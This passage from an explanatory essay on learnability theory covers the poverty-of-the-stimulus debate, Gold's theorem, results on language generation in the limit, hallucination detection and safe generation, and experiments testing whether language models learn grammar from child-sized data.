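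Context can also settle questions about grammar without anyone being corrected. In "John has a blue glass but Alice doesn't have one," "one" can stand for "blue glass", not just "glass". The linguist C. L. Baker thought a child could discover this only in unusual circumstances, such as hearing the sentence when Alice clearly has a glass of another colour. Pullum and Scholz reply that the situation only has to suggest the longer meaning, and they found examples almost at once. In a television soap opera, one character describes a sensitive, supportive man and asks where they make guys like this. The other answers, "I've never seen one up close." That character has certainly seen a guy up close, so "one" must mean a guy of that kind.

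Pauses and intonation help children hear where clauses begin, but this can make a sentence less useful as evidence. Pullum and Scholz suggested that "If you don't need this, can I have it?" counts against the first-auxiliary rule, which would move "don't" to the front. Legate and Yang replied that a child who hears the new clause begin can apply the rule to "I can have it" alone and get the right result.

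Adding such information doesn't by itself exempt a learner from Gold's theorem because, as Johnson warns, the "sentences" in the model can already include it. The information helps only if it changes the class of languages or restricts the data.

Adding meanings to the chain shows the difference. If *a*ⁿ always refers to exactly *n* objects, each language still contains everything in the smaller ones, and the class is still unlearnable. Now suppose that speakers of Lₙ use their longest string for *n* or more objects, like people who count "one, two, many", while speakers of L∞ always count exactly. Speakers of L₃ will sometimes say *aaa* about seven sheep, which speakers of the larger languages never do, so none of these languages contains another any more. A learner can guess L∞ until it meets a string that refers to more objects than it has *a*s, and then guess the language in which that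 string is the longest. This learner succeeds on every text that includes the meanings.

Reliable corrections help by restricting the data. The proof depends on a case in which a child guesses too large a language and never hears anything that conflicts with it. That case can't occur if her parents always object to a wrong string.

### How rare the decisive sentences are

Chomsky's argument about auxiliaries depends on the claim that people hardly ever hear sentences that distinguish between his two rules, not on any claim about corrections. Pullum and Scholz looked for such sentences and found some in every collection they tried, including the *Wall Street Journal*, Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest* and scripts of the television comedy *Mork and Mindy*. They also searched recordings of adults talking to a girl called Nina and found three examples in one session from when she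 was just over two, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" The first-auxiliary rule would have produced "Where was the other dolly that in here is?"

Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many decisive questions a child would hear. Betty Hart and Todd Risley had calculated that a child in an American family on welfare hears about 10 million words by the age of three, a third as many as a child in a professional household. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. If 30% of them are questions and 1% of the questions are decisive, the child hears 7,500 decisive questions. Pullum and Scholz added that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the child would still hear 750.

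Legate and Yang objected that the *Wall Street Journal* isn't speech to children, and that Pullum and Scholz took Nina's three examples from a session with more decisive sentences than any of the other 55. They counted every decisive question in the recordings of Nina and of Adam, the boy whose data Perfors and colleagues later used.

| | Nina | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
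| Questions | 20,651 | 8,889 |
| Decisive yes-or-no questions | 0 | 0 |
| Decisive questions with "where", "what" and so on | 14 | 4 |
| Decisive share of questions | 0.068% | 0.045% |
| Decisive share of all sentences | 0.030% | 0.020% |

To judge whether this is enough, Legate and Yang compared it with the evidence for other grammatical rules. They reasoned that if children settle two either-or questions about grammar at the same age, the decisive evidence for each should be about equally common. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects at about three. Linguists have argued that children learn this from sentences like "There is a train", where "there" fills the subject position without referring to anything. Legate and Yang found that such sentences made up about 1.2% of a sample (140 of 11,214). Children learning German and Dutch master the verb-second rule at about the same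 age, and the decisive sentences for that rule also make up about 1.2%. The youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's experiment was three years and two months old, so Legate and Yang expected a similar figure for the auxiliary rule, but the share in speech to Nina is 40 times lower.

A reviewer suggested that 1.2% might be more than children need. The reply was that children would then have learned these rules sooner, as French children do with a rule about where the verb goes. The decisive sentences for that rule make up about 7% of what French children hear, and the children follow the rule by eighteen months of age.

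The two sides' counts are closer than they seem. At Legate and Yang's rates, a child who hears 2.5 million utterances would hear between 340 and 750 decisive questions by age three, depending on whose recordings we use and whether we scale by questions or by all sentences. That is close to Pullum and Scholz's lower figure. The two sides disagree about whether several hundred examples are enough. By the same method, the child would hear about 30,000 sentences like "There is a train".

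The benchmark depends on having the right theory of which sentences are decisive. Nearly every English sentence has a subject, so a learner who could use all of them would have far more evidence than 1.2%. The age at which children know the rule for questions is also uncertain, since the children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment were as old as five years and eleven months. The experimenters asked children to find out "if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". MacWhinney argues that a child could repeat "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse" as a single chunk, which would show little about her rule for questions.

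Chomsky was nearly right about yes-or-no questions like his own example. MacWhinney found only one decisive case in about 3 million utterances to children, which means many children probably never hear one before they are three. He also found hundreds of decisive questions that begin with words like "where" and "which", but those help only if the child applies the same rule to both kinds of question.

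Legate and Yang point out that a child without innate knowledge would have to reject many other rules, such as fronting the last auxiliary, or the one whose position is a prime number. Everyday questions like "Can you see what he is doing?" rule out fronting the last auxiliary, and a learner that prefers simple rules would hardly consider the prime-number rule. But these replies rely on a bias toward simple rules, and Legate and Yang would say that needing such a bias supports their case.

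### Why a theorem also needs a count

Pullum and Scholz divide an argument from missing evidence into five tasks. A linguist has to describe what children know, specify the sentences that could teach it, show that nobody could learn it without them, show that children don't hear them, and show that children learn it anyway. Their example of something nobody could learn without hearing it is the phrase "by and large", because no other English phrase has the same structure. If someone who had never heard the phrase still knew it was English, the argument would succeed.

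Only the claim that nobody could learn without the decisive sentences is mathematical, and Pullum and Scholz accepted it for the auxiliary rule without a proof. Perfors and colleagues tested grammars that generated the right question even though the data contained none like it, which gives some reason to doubt the claim. Researchers can now test it by training language models on text that leaves out the decisive sentences.

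The other tasks are empirical, and each can go wrong. Peter Gordon argued that children know to say "mice-eater" but not "rats-eater", although compounds with irregular plurals are very rare in English text. His count of these compounds was sound, but Pullum and Scholz found that adults freely use regular plurals in compounds like "securities-dealer", so the rule children supposedly knew was false.

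A count also depends on what the researcher searches for. In 1973 John Kimball reported finding no sentence like "It may have been raining" in a million sentences. MacWhinney searched about 3 million sentences from recordings of children's conversations and found "may have been" five times, but "might", "could", "should" or "would have been" 136 times. Not all of these would have been followed by another verb, but a child who treats these auxiliaries alike has much more to learn from than Kimball's search suggested.

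As in the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate, when a proof shows that an AI cannot learn something from one kind of data, someone still has to find out what other data the system receives and how much of it is relevant.

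## Check whether the goal is stricter than needed: identifying a language and generating it

Gold's learner has to identify the language it hears, but a system that only generates sentences may never need to. So even when a proof's other conditions hold, it is worth checking whether the task requires what the proof shows to be impossible.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's setting, including the adversary who orders the sentences, and changed only the goal. After each sentence, their learner outputs a string instead of guessing a language. It achieves what they call generation in the limit if, from some point on, every string it outputs is a sentence of the target language that has not yet appeared in the text.

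"Language Generation in the Limit" proves that a single algorithm can learn to generate new sentences of the target language for every countable class of infinite languages, meaning one whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The proof assumes nothing about probabilities. The languages must be infinite because a generator would eventually run out of new sentences in a finite one.

### Generating without identifying

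A class of languages that no learner can identify shows how this is possible. It consists of L∞, which contains every string of *a*'s, and the languages M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where Mₙ lacks only *a*ⁿ.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm works through a list of the languages, here L∞, M₁, M₂ and so on. At step *t*, it does the following:

1. Take the first *t* languages and discard any that lacks a sentence seen so far.
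2. Mark each remaining language that lies inside every remaining language above it in the list.
3. Output a new string from the last marked language.

Suppose the target is M₃, the text begins *a*, *aa*, *aaaa*, *aaaaa*, and the algorithm always outputs the shortest new string. Its first output is *aa*, which is correct. At steps 2 and 3, only L∞ fits the data, so the algorithm outputs *aaa*, which is wrong. At step 4, M₃ enters the list. It fits the data and lies inside L∞, so the algorithm switches to it and outputs *aaaaaa*. No later language replaces M₃, because they all contain *aaa*, and the algorithm makes no more mistakes.

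If the target is L∞, every output is correct from the start, because every language in the class is part of L∞. The algorithm may still never settle on a language, because a text can leave out a string until the algorithm chooses the language without it, then include that string and leave out another, and so on forever. So the algorithm can fail to identify L∞ and still generate only correct strings.

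The general proof starts from the fact that only finitely many languages come before the target in the list. Those that lack a sentence of the target eventually drop out, and the rest contain the whole target. From then on, the algorithm always marks the target once it has reached that point in the list, and any marked language further down must lie inside the target. The last marked language is therefore either the target or a part of it. A computer may be unable to tell whether one infinite language lies inside another, so the full algorithm compares growing finite portions of them.

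For this one class, the answer changes several times as the goal changes:

| What the learner must eventually do | Possible? |
|---|---|
| Name the language | No |
| Give two guesses, one of them right | Yes |
| Output only new, correct strings | Yes |
| Also cover about half of the language | Yes |
| Offer every unseen correct string and no others | No |
| Settle on one infinite set of correct strings | No |
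| Know that its outputs are correct | No |
| Tell whether another system ever produces an incorrect string | No |
| Do the same after seeing every string labelled correct or incorrect | Yes |

Someone with a practical problem has to work out which of these goals it resembles, because a theorem about a related goal can make a solvable problem look impossible, or the reverse.

### How much of the language the generator covers

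A generator can be correct while using very little of the language. Suppose a class contains L∞ and every language made of a finite set of strings plus all strings whose length is a multiple of some number. Any sample fits the language made of that sample plus all strings whose length is a multiple of a million. If the target is L∞, a generator that switches to this language stays correct, but its new outputs come from only a millionth of the strings. It may later switch to an even narrower language.

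Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They compared the algorithm's early mistakes with hallucination, in which a language model produces fluent but false statements. They left open whether a generator must give up breadth to avoid errors.

How hard it is to generate a language with breadth depends on how we measure breadth. The strictest demand is that the generator eventually offer exactly the correct strings it hasn't seen. Adding the strings it has seen would then give the whole language, so this is as hard as identification. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas, who studied the trade-off in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) and later work, proved that a generator can meet this demand exactly when the class meets Angluin's condition. According to *Flood and Harvest*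 (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), they also proved that a generator can meet it for every class if it is given examples of incorrect strings too.

*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) describes two more negative results. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju found classes of languages for which no generator can produce all the rest of the language if the text stops at some finite point. Bai and colleagues proved a similar limit for texts that contain finitely many wrong strings.

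Kleinberg and Wei set a weaker goal. They put the target language's sentences in order and measured what fraction of the first *n* the generator ever outputs as *n* grows. With the original algorithm, this fraction can shrink to zero. They found another algorithm that guarantees a fraction of at least 1/2 in the long run for every countable class of languages. No generator can guarantee more, even if it knows the language, because the adversary can show about half of the sentences before the generator outputs them.

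They also let the adversary leave out some sentences forever, which Gold's definition of a text forbids. Generation is still possible as long as the text includes infinitely many of the language's sentences. If the text covers at least a fraction α of the language in the same long-run sense, a generator can guarantee that its output covers at least α/2 of the language.

This kind of average can hide large gaps. A generator that missed every string with between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ + *k* letters, for every *k*, could still cover a fraction that approaches 1. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei therefore measured coverage on every long stretch of the language. For some classes, any generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily long stretches almost empty. If nearby strings represent related texts, an empty stretch might be a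 topic the generator rarely writes about.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026) prove in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that the best possible local coverage can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the target and the class. When strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best value for every target. In two or more dimensions, doing best on one possible target can require doing worse on another, and language models usually represent texts as points in many dimensions. When targets conflict in this way, the designer has to decide which ones matter most.

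Permitting a small share of errors can greatly increase how much a system can generate. Li and colleagues consider a system that generates mathematics with the help of a proof checker. The checker guarantees that a theorem is true, but not that it is worth knowing, so the system learns what is valuable from a literature that contains a fraction α of the valuable theorems. In one family of cases, a system that may output only finitely many worthless theorems can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones. If it may output infinitely many, even at a rate that falls towards zero, it can cover 1 − α/2. When α is 20%, the limit rises from 10% to 90%.

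For a child, generation is too weak a goal. A child who said only "That is good", "That is very good", "That is very, very good" and so on would generate correct English forever. But English speakers also understand sentences they would never have produced and reject strings like "Kicked Mary the boy". Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem therefore doesn't explain how children learn language. A child's goal lies somewhere between Kleinberg and Mullainathan's and Gold's, as in Johnson's notion of an acquirable language, where the language the child learns only has to be similar enough to the target.

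### Extra guesses, deadlines and certainty

Another way to relax Gold's goal is to allow the learner several guesses at once. Two guesses are enough for the class of languages that lack at most one string. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) shows this with an equivalent example. The learner always guesses L∞, and its second guess is the language that lacks only the shortest string not yet seen. If the target is M₅, which lacks only *aaaaa*, the four shorter strings eventually appear and *aaaaa* never does, so the second guess settles on M₅.

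If the class also includes languages that lack two strings, two guesses are no longer enough. Charikar and colleagues proved that *k* guesses work exactly when we can divide the class into *k* identifiable parts. Three guesses work here, one for L∞, one for the languages that lack one string and one for the languages that lack two. A short list of guesses helps only if the user can act without knowing which one is right or has another way to choose.

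Generation can also be guaranteed after a fixed number of examples in some cases where identification can't. Suppose the target contains either all strings or only those of even length. However many even-length strings the learner sees, it can't be sure which language is the target, but from the start it can safely output even-length strings, which belong to both languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any finite class of infinite languages, a generator can always be correct after a fixed number of distinct examples.

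For infinite classes, the order of "for every" and "there exists" matters again. Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, translated results from thirty papers in this field into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They distinguish three goals:

- One number of examples is enough for every language in the class.
- Each language has its own number, which works for every text.
- The waiting time may depend on both the language and the text.

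Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general theorem gives only the last guarantee, which can take very long to be met. Arenas and colleagues found in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* that the number of examples needed is infeasible even for regular and context-free languages. So a proof that something is possible in the limit is no better a guide to practice than a proof that it is impossible.

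The generator also does not detect when it has become correct. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that must eventually announce, correctly, that everything in their current infinite set of outputs is correct. This is possible if the target is an arithmetic progression, because seeing 5 and 8 guarantees that 11, 14, 17 and so on belong too. It is impossible for the class of languages that lack at most one string, because any string the learner hasn't seen could be the missing one.

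Mansouri and colleagues also consider learners that must settle on one infinite set of correct outputs but needn't detect that they have done so. A learner that can check whether particular strings belong to the target can always meet this goal, but it can't always detect that it has. A company that wants to release a system only once it is reliable would need the stricter goal, which requires the learner to detect its own success.

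### Detecting another system's errors

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program can tell if a language model hallucinates. In their setup, the target language is the set of true statements. The program sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model can produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether the model ever produces a false statement. They proved that this is possible for exactly those classes of languages that are identifiable.

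A learner that can identify the language can detect hallucinations by checking the model's possible outputs against that language one by one. A working detector can also be used to identify the language. We treat each language in the list as a model's set of possible outputs. If the language lacks a true statement, that statement will eventually appear in the text. If it contains all the true statements and some false ones, the detector will eventually report a hallucination. The first language in the list to survive both tests is the target.

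For example, a model that can produce every string of *a*'s hallucinates if the target is M₇ but not if the target is L∞. A detector therefore has to distinguish these two languages, which a generator never has to do.

Angluin's condition also exposes a mistake in Karbasi and colleagues' example. Their languages are the positive whole numbers, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on. They say that no detector works for this class. But the smallest number in each language is a tell-tale for it, so a learner can identify the target by guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. Their theorem then implies that a detector exists.

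If the detector instead eventually receives every possible statement, labelled true or false, like a learner with Gold's informant, detection is possible for every countable class. The detector only has to wait for a statement labelled false that the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is limited because human raters label only a small sample of possible statements.

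The impossibility result also uses a demanding standard, since one false statement among infinitely many counts as hallucination. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that only have to report whether the share of false outputs exceeds some threshold. Many users would probably be satisfied with such a detector.

### Generating only what is safe

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, add a harmful language to the problem. The learner sees examples from the target language and from the harmful one, each labelled with its source. It must eventually output only new strings that are in the target language but not in the harmful one. If the number of such strings is finite, it must eventually output a special symbol instead. They proved that no learner can do this for every pair of classes.

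For example, suppose the learner knows that the target is L∞. The harmful language contains all the even-length strings and either the odd-length strings up to some limit or all of them. As long as the adversary has labelled only short odd-length strings harmful, the learner must at some point output a longer one, since it might be safe. The adversary then extends the limit past that string and waits for the learner to output another. If this goes on forever, every string turns out to be harmful, so the learner should have settled on the special symbol, but it kept producing strings. This is Gold's argument with a growing harmful language in place of a growing target.

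In this example, the whole difficulty comes from the special symbol. If the learner could output anything when no safe string exists, it would succeed by always choosing an odd-length string longer than any string labelled harmful.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues claim that safe generation is at least as hard as identification even without the symbol, but their proof has a gap. They use a safe generator to sort the languages that fit the data, placing smaller ones before larger ones that contain them, and then guess the first. This has the same problem as Cautious Connie, because they assume that after some time no smaller language fits the data. If there are infinitely many smaller languages, new ones that fit can keep entering the list. Their separate proof for the version with the symbol doesn't use this step.

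Such mistakes are a reason to read a new impossibility proof closely. Li and Zhang catalogued 405 claims and list 14 as inconsistent or contradicted as stated, and another 5 as underspecified or having a gap in the proof. They also found a false intermediate claim in a paper by Charikar and Pabbaraju, and repaired the proof without changing the theorem.

Safe generation becomes possible if infinitely many safe strings remain for every possible pair of target and harmful languages. The learner can use Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm to guess a language that eventually lies inside the target. As its guess for the harmful language, it takes the first language in the list that contains every harmful example seen so far. This guess eventually stops changing, and it then contains every harmful string, because any missing one would eventually appear and rule it out. The learner outputs strings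 that are in its target guess but not in its harmful guess.

An AI assistant would meet this condition if it always had infinitely many harmless ways to refuse a request. But it could then achieve safe generation by refusing everything, so its designers would also have to specify how much of the safe language it must cover.

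## Compare the proof with systems that already learn

A quick way to test an impossibility claim is to check whether the same argument would rule out something that already works. The debate over Gold's theorem uses children as its example, but nobody can control everything a child hears, whereas researchers can choose every word they train a language model on.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Its designers decide how the network processes words, but they don't give it rules of grammar or a list of nouns and verbs. Researchers can calculate the probability it gives a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities it gives each word in turn. They can then test its grammar by checking whether it gives "The dog is hungry" a higher probability than "The dog are hungry".

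### What large models have settled

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out that people can now have long, fluent and coherent conversations with the best models. Models also do well on narrower tests of grammar. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pairs of sentences and asked which was grammatical. It chose correctly at least 91% of the time on each of nine sentence types. On questions like "Will the man who did read the book leave?", which require Chomsky's main-clause rule, it was right 99.8% of the time.

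Companies also train such models on people's ratings of their answers, which might supply some negative evidence. GPT-2, an older model that learned only by predicting text, still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 79% of the sentence pairs that test question formation.

These results refute the claim that no learner can acquire a rich grammar from text unless it starts with grammatical rules. They don't conflict with Gold's theorem, because the models' training text wasn't arranged to mislead them, and nobody has shown that the models identify English exactly.

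The results also leave open the narrower claim that children need innate grammar. GPT-2 learned from several billion words (40 gigabytes of text), whereas a child hears fewer than 100 million by age five. With that much more text, a model might succeed where a child with the same biases would fail.

The models also don't show that a learner can do without inductive bias. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained neural networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order instead of the main-clause rule, which is based on phrases. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same data but changed the training task, and their models learned the main-clause rule, according to Futrell and Mahowald. Nobody had added any grammar, so the useful bias came from the training task.

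### A test on as much text as a child hears

Yang and colleagues trained new models on datasets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from 6 to 60 million. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller datasets was transcribed speech, including speech to children and film subtitles, and the rest was simple writing, such as short stories.

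Their test, POSH-Bench, covers four constructions that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar:

| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
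| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of. Binding rules determine which noun a word like "herself" can refer to. The last construction is odd because English speakers accept "Who do you want to laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

Yang and colleagues divided the four constructions into nine types and wrote 500 sentence pairs for each. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

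To see whether models need the decisive sentences, Yang and colleagues removed them from the collections of up to 50 million words. They deleted every question with a relative clause attached to its subject, about 0.2% of all sentences, and every sentence in which a word like "herself" came after at least two nouns or pronouns, about 0.07%. They then checked by hand 1,000 likely candidates among the remaining sentences for each construction, and found no decisive questions and only six decisive sentences for binding. They removed nothing for islands or "wanna" because they couldn't identify any sentences that teach those rules directly.

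The table gives the percentage of correct choices by transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. The last column is for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from statistics on runs of up to five words.

| Construction | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million, nothing removed | 5-gram, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 58.3 |
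| Question formation | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 60.7 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 45.3 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 77.4 |

After training on 10 million words, the transformers scored above chance on all four constructions. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn rules based on phrases from indirect evidence alone. But the 5-gram model, which can't represent nested phrases, beat the transformers on question formation and matched them on "wanna". Scores above chance on those two constructions are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned such rules. The results on islands and binding are better evidence, because the transformers beat the 5-gram model on both and their lead grew with more text.

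Performance on question formation, Chomsky's example, didn't improve with scale. When the transformers were trained on 100 million words, their score was no longer reliably above chance. They did worst on sentences like "Will the man who the boy did see leave?", in which the man is the object of the relative clause. Training on Wikipedia text gave somewhat better scores, between 58.7% and 61.0%, although Yang and colleagues write in their discussion that the child-like text worked better.

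Putting the decisive questions back made almost no difference. With them, the transformers scored 55.0%, 53.3% and 54.1% on the three smaller collections. Pullum and Scholz had argued with Legate and Yang about whether a few hundred such questions would be enough for a child. They were not enough for these models. But since the models didn't learn the rule with or without them, the experiment can't show which evidence would teach it.

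Children seem to make better use of what they hear. On binding, they improved from 57.5% correct at about four to 89.4% at six, while the transformers reached only 73.1% with 100 million words. On question formation, the younger children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment were right 38% of the time and the older ones 80%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. The children had to ask questions or act out sentences, and a child producing a question doesn't have a 50% chance of guessing right.

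The gap is what we would expect if children have innate knowledge of grammar, as nativists claim. But children also get information that these models didn't, such as what people mean and what is happening around them.

### Adding a bias

If the models lack a bias that children have, adding the right one should help. Yang and colleagues tried three, each on a small transformer with 10 million words:

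- Before it saw any English, the model trained on strings of nested brackets, which might prepare it for nested phrases.
- The model learned to attend to words according to their grammatical relations, which a separate program had worked out for each sentence.
- The model concentrated on nearby words at first and gradually took in more, to imitate a child's growing memory.

The bias toward grammatical relations gave the best results on three broader tests of English grammar. On POSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The grammatical-relations bias helped with binding and question formation but not with islands. Nested brackets helped with islands, but only when combined with the memory limit.

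Berwick and colleagues distinguish learning that sentences contain nested phrases from learning that rules depend on those phrases. These results fit that distinction, since a model that had learned more about phrases wasn't reliably better at the rules linguists care about. The results don't show that a stronger innate bias would fail, because Yang and colleagues tried only one version of each bias. They suggest that a learner may need several biases in combination.

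### Possible and impossible languages

A learner can also be too flexible, which was Heinz's objection to Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner. In a 2023 article in *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull objected similarly to ChatGPT, writing that such programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily. If that were true, a model's success with English would do little to explain why human languages have the rules they do.

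Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested the claim in 2024 by training small models on altered versions of English that no community would speak. They shuffled the words in some versions. In others, they put the verb's marker exactly four words after the verb, so that a speaker would have to count. The models had more trouble with these versions than with more natural ones, which is evidence against Chomsky's claim that the two are equally easy to learn.

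The linguist Tim Hunter objected to the comparison because the natural version put the marker right next to the verb, so the counting version differed in distance as well as in the kind of rule. To show that models resist counting, researchers would need to compare the counting rule with one that puts the marker just as far away but depends on phrases. Also, models that learn such a language slowly can still learn it, whereas children could not if universal grammar were a hard limit.

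*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) looked for a bias that models and people share. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". In 2014, Culbertson and Adger taught people an invented language using only phrases with one modifier, such as the equivalents of "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs". When the learners then had to combine modifiers, they tended to put the adjective closest to the noun, then the number, then a word like "these".

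Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld gave models the same problem in English. They took about 100 million words and word fragments from Wikipedia and split every phrase with several modifiers into versions with one modifier each. Models trained on this text still preferred the normal order in 70% to 76% of test phrases, depending on model size. A general learner can therefore develop this preference without seeing any examples of the order it prefers.

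The models may not prefer it for the same reasons as people. Their preference was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs" and weakest for phrases like "these fluffy dogs", where people's is usually strongest. Some psychologists think people put adjectives next to nouns because the two so often occur together, but the strength of those associations didn't explain the models' choices.

### Are the models evidence about people?

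In *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald argued that linguists should study language models, and in 2026 they replied to about 25 commentaries. They see the models as examples of how a system quite unlike what linguists had assumed can learn and represent grammatical structure. They consider linguistic theory the best account of human grammar and don't think the models replace it.

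Several critics denied that the models have learned grammar in the relevant sense. Bolhuis and colleagues, as quoted by Futrell and Mahowald, call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and need vast amounts of text. They argue that human language depends on a system in the mind that generates hierarchical structures of thought.

Futrell and Mahowald accept most of that description but deny that the conclusion follows. Chomsky showed in 1957 that simple statistics about neighbouring words can't capture grammar. But a system that learns from strings of words can represent something more abstract, just as people learn from sounds but represent more than sounds. Horning's grammars, for example, were both probabilistic and hierarchical. Researchers have also found hierarchical structure inside language models and altered it to see how the output changed.

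Murphy and colleagues replied that the models "fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure". In a study they cite, researchers told models that a "glart" is an alien and that "glart" can also mean to please, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. When they tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the answer Murphy and colleagues wanted. Futrell and Mahowald add that answering questions about grammar is a different skill from using it, and that many people would fail this question.

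Philip Resnik, as well as Nair and Phillips, raised a more serious difficulty for learning about children from models. A model and a person may produce the same sentences by different methods. Futrell and Mahowald agree that researchers have to work out which similarities matter. They also warn against treating the limits of today's research, such as its focus on English, as limits on what models could ever show.

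Other critics thought the moderate tone was misleading. Howitt and Lidz wrote that Futrell and Mahowald side "aggressively" with people who think language models make linguistic theory unnecessary, and Rawski and Heinz called the pair's centrism "an illusion". But whether linguistics should change is a separate question from whether a general learner can acquire grammar from text. A linguist can accept that a general learner can do this and still believe that children learn grammar differently.

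### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes an impossibility claim about learning human behaviour in general. It claims to prove that creating AI with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time or data needed becomes astronomical as situations get more complex. It concludes that any system built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy". The paper applies this to abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind, so language models are a fair test of the claim.

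Their theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train an AI on examples of what people do. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with a behaviour *b*. The examples are random draws from a distribution D. For each situation, some set B*ₛ* of the possible behaviours B is human-like. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

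Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*|/|B| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. For example, if situations have 100 bits, one of two behaviours is right and the margin is 1/*n*², the program only has to be right 50.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. She only needs a non-negligible chance of success.

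She has other advantages over a real engineer. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method anyone might ever invent, and a suitable program definitely exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard in practice.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw as many examples as you like, each a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1. You also have a guarantee that one of two things is true:

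- Some fast program of at most *k* bits gives every string the right label.
- No program of at most *k* bits does noticeably better than guessing.

The problem is to determine which is true. Testing a program is easy, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, far too many to try. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast method can always solve it unless P = NP.

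Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on new strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

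If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find a program that beats guessing on at least one attempt. If no perfect program exists, no program of the permitted length can beat guessing. Checking whether any attempt beat guessing would therefore almost always correctly show whether a perfect program exists. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

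### What else the proof would forbid

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, applied the same proof to image classification. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across many kinds of task.) Nothing in the mathematics refers to human behaviour, so the situations could be photographs and the behaviours the names of the objects in them. The proof would then imply that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012.

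Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, which is learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A computer can easily learn this from examples, however large the images are, yet the same proof would apply. This answers the objection that ImageNet is a narrow task, whereas human behaviour covers an unlimited range of situations.

The mistake is in the step that gives the labelled strings to Dr. Ingenia's method. She needs a method that works when D is the distribution of human behaviour. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, and a method that works on human behaviour may fail on them. The reduction works only if her method must succeed on every such distribution.

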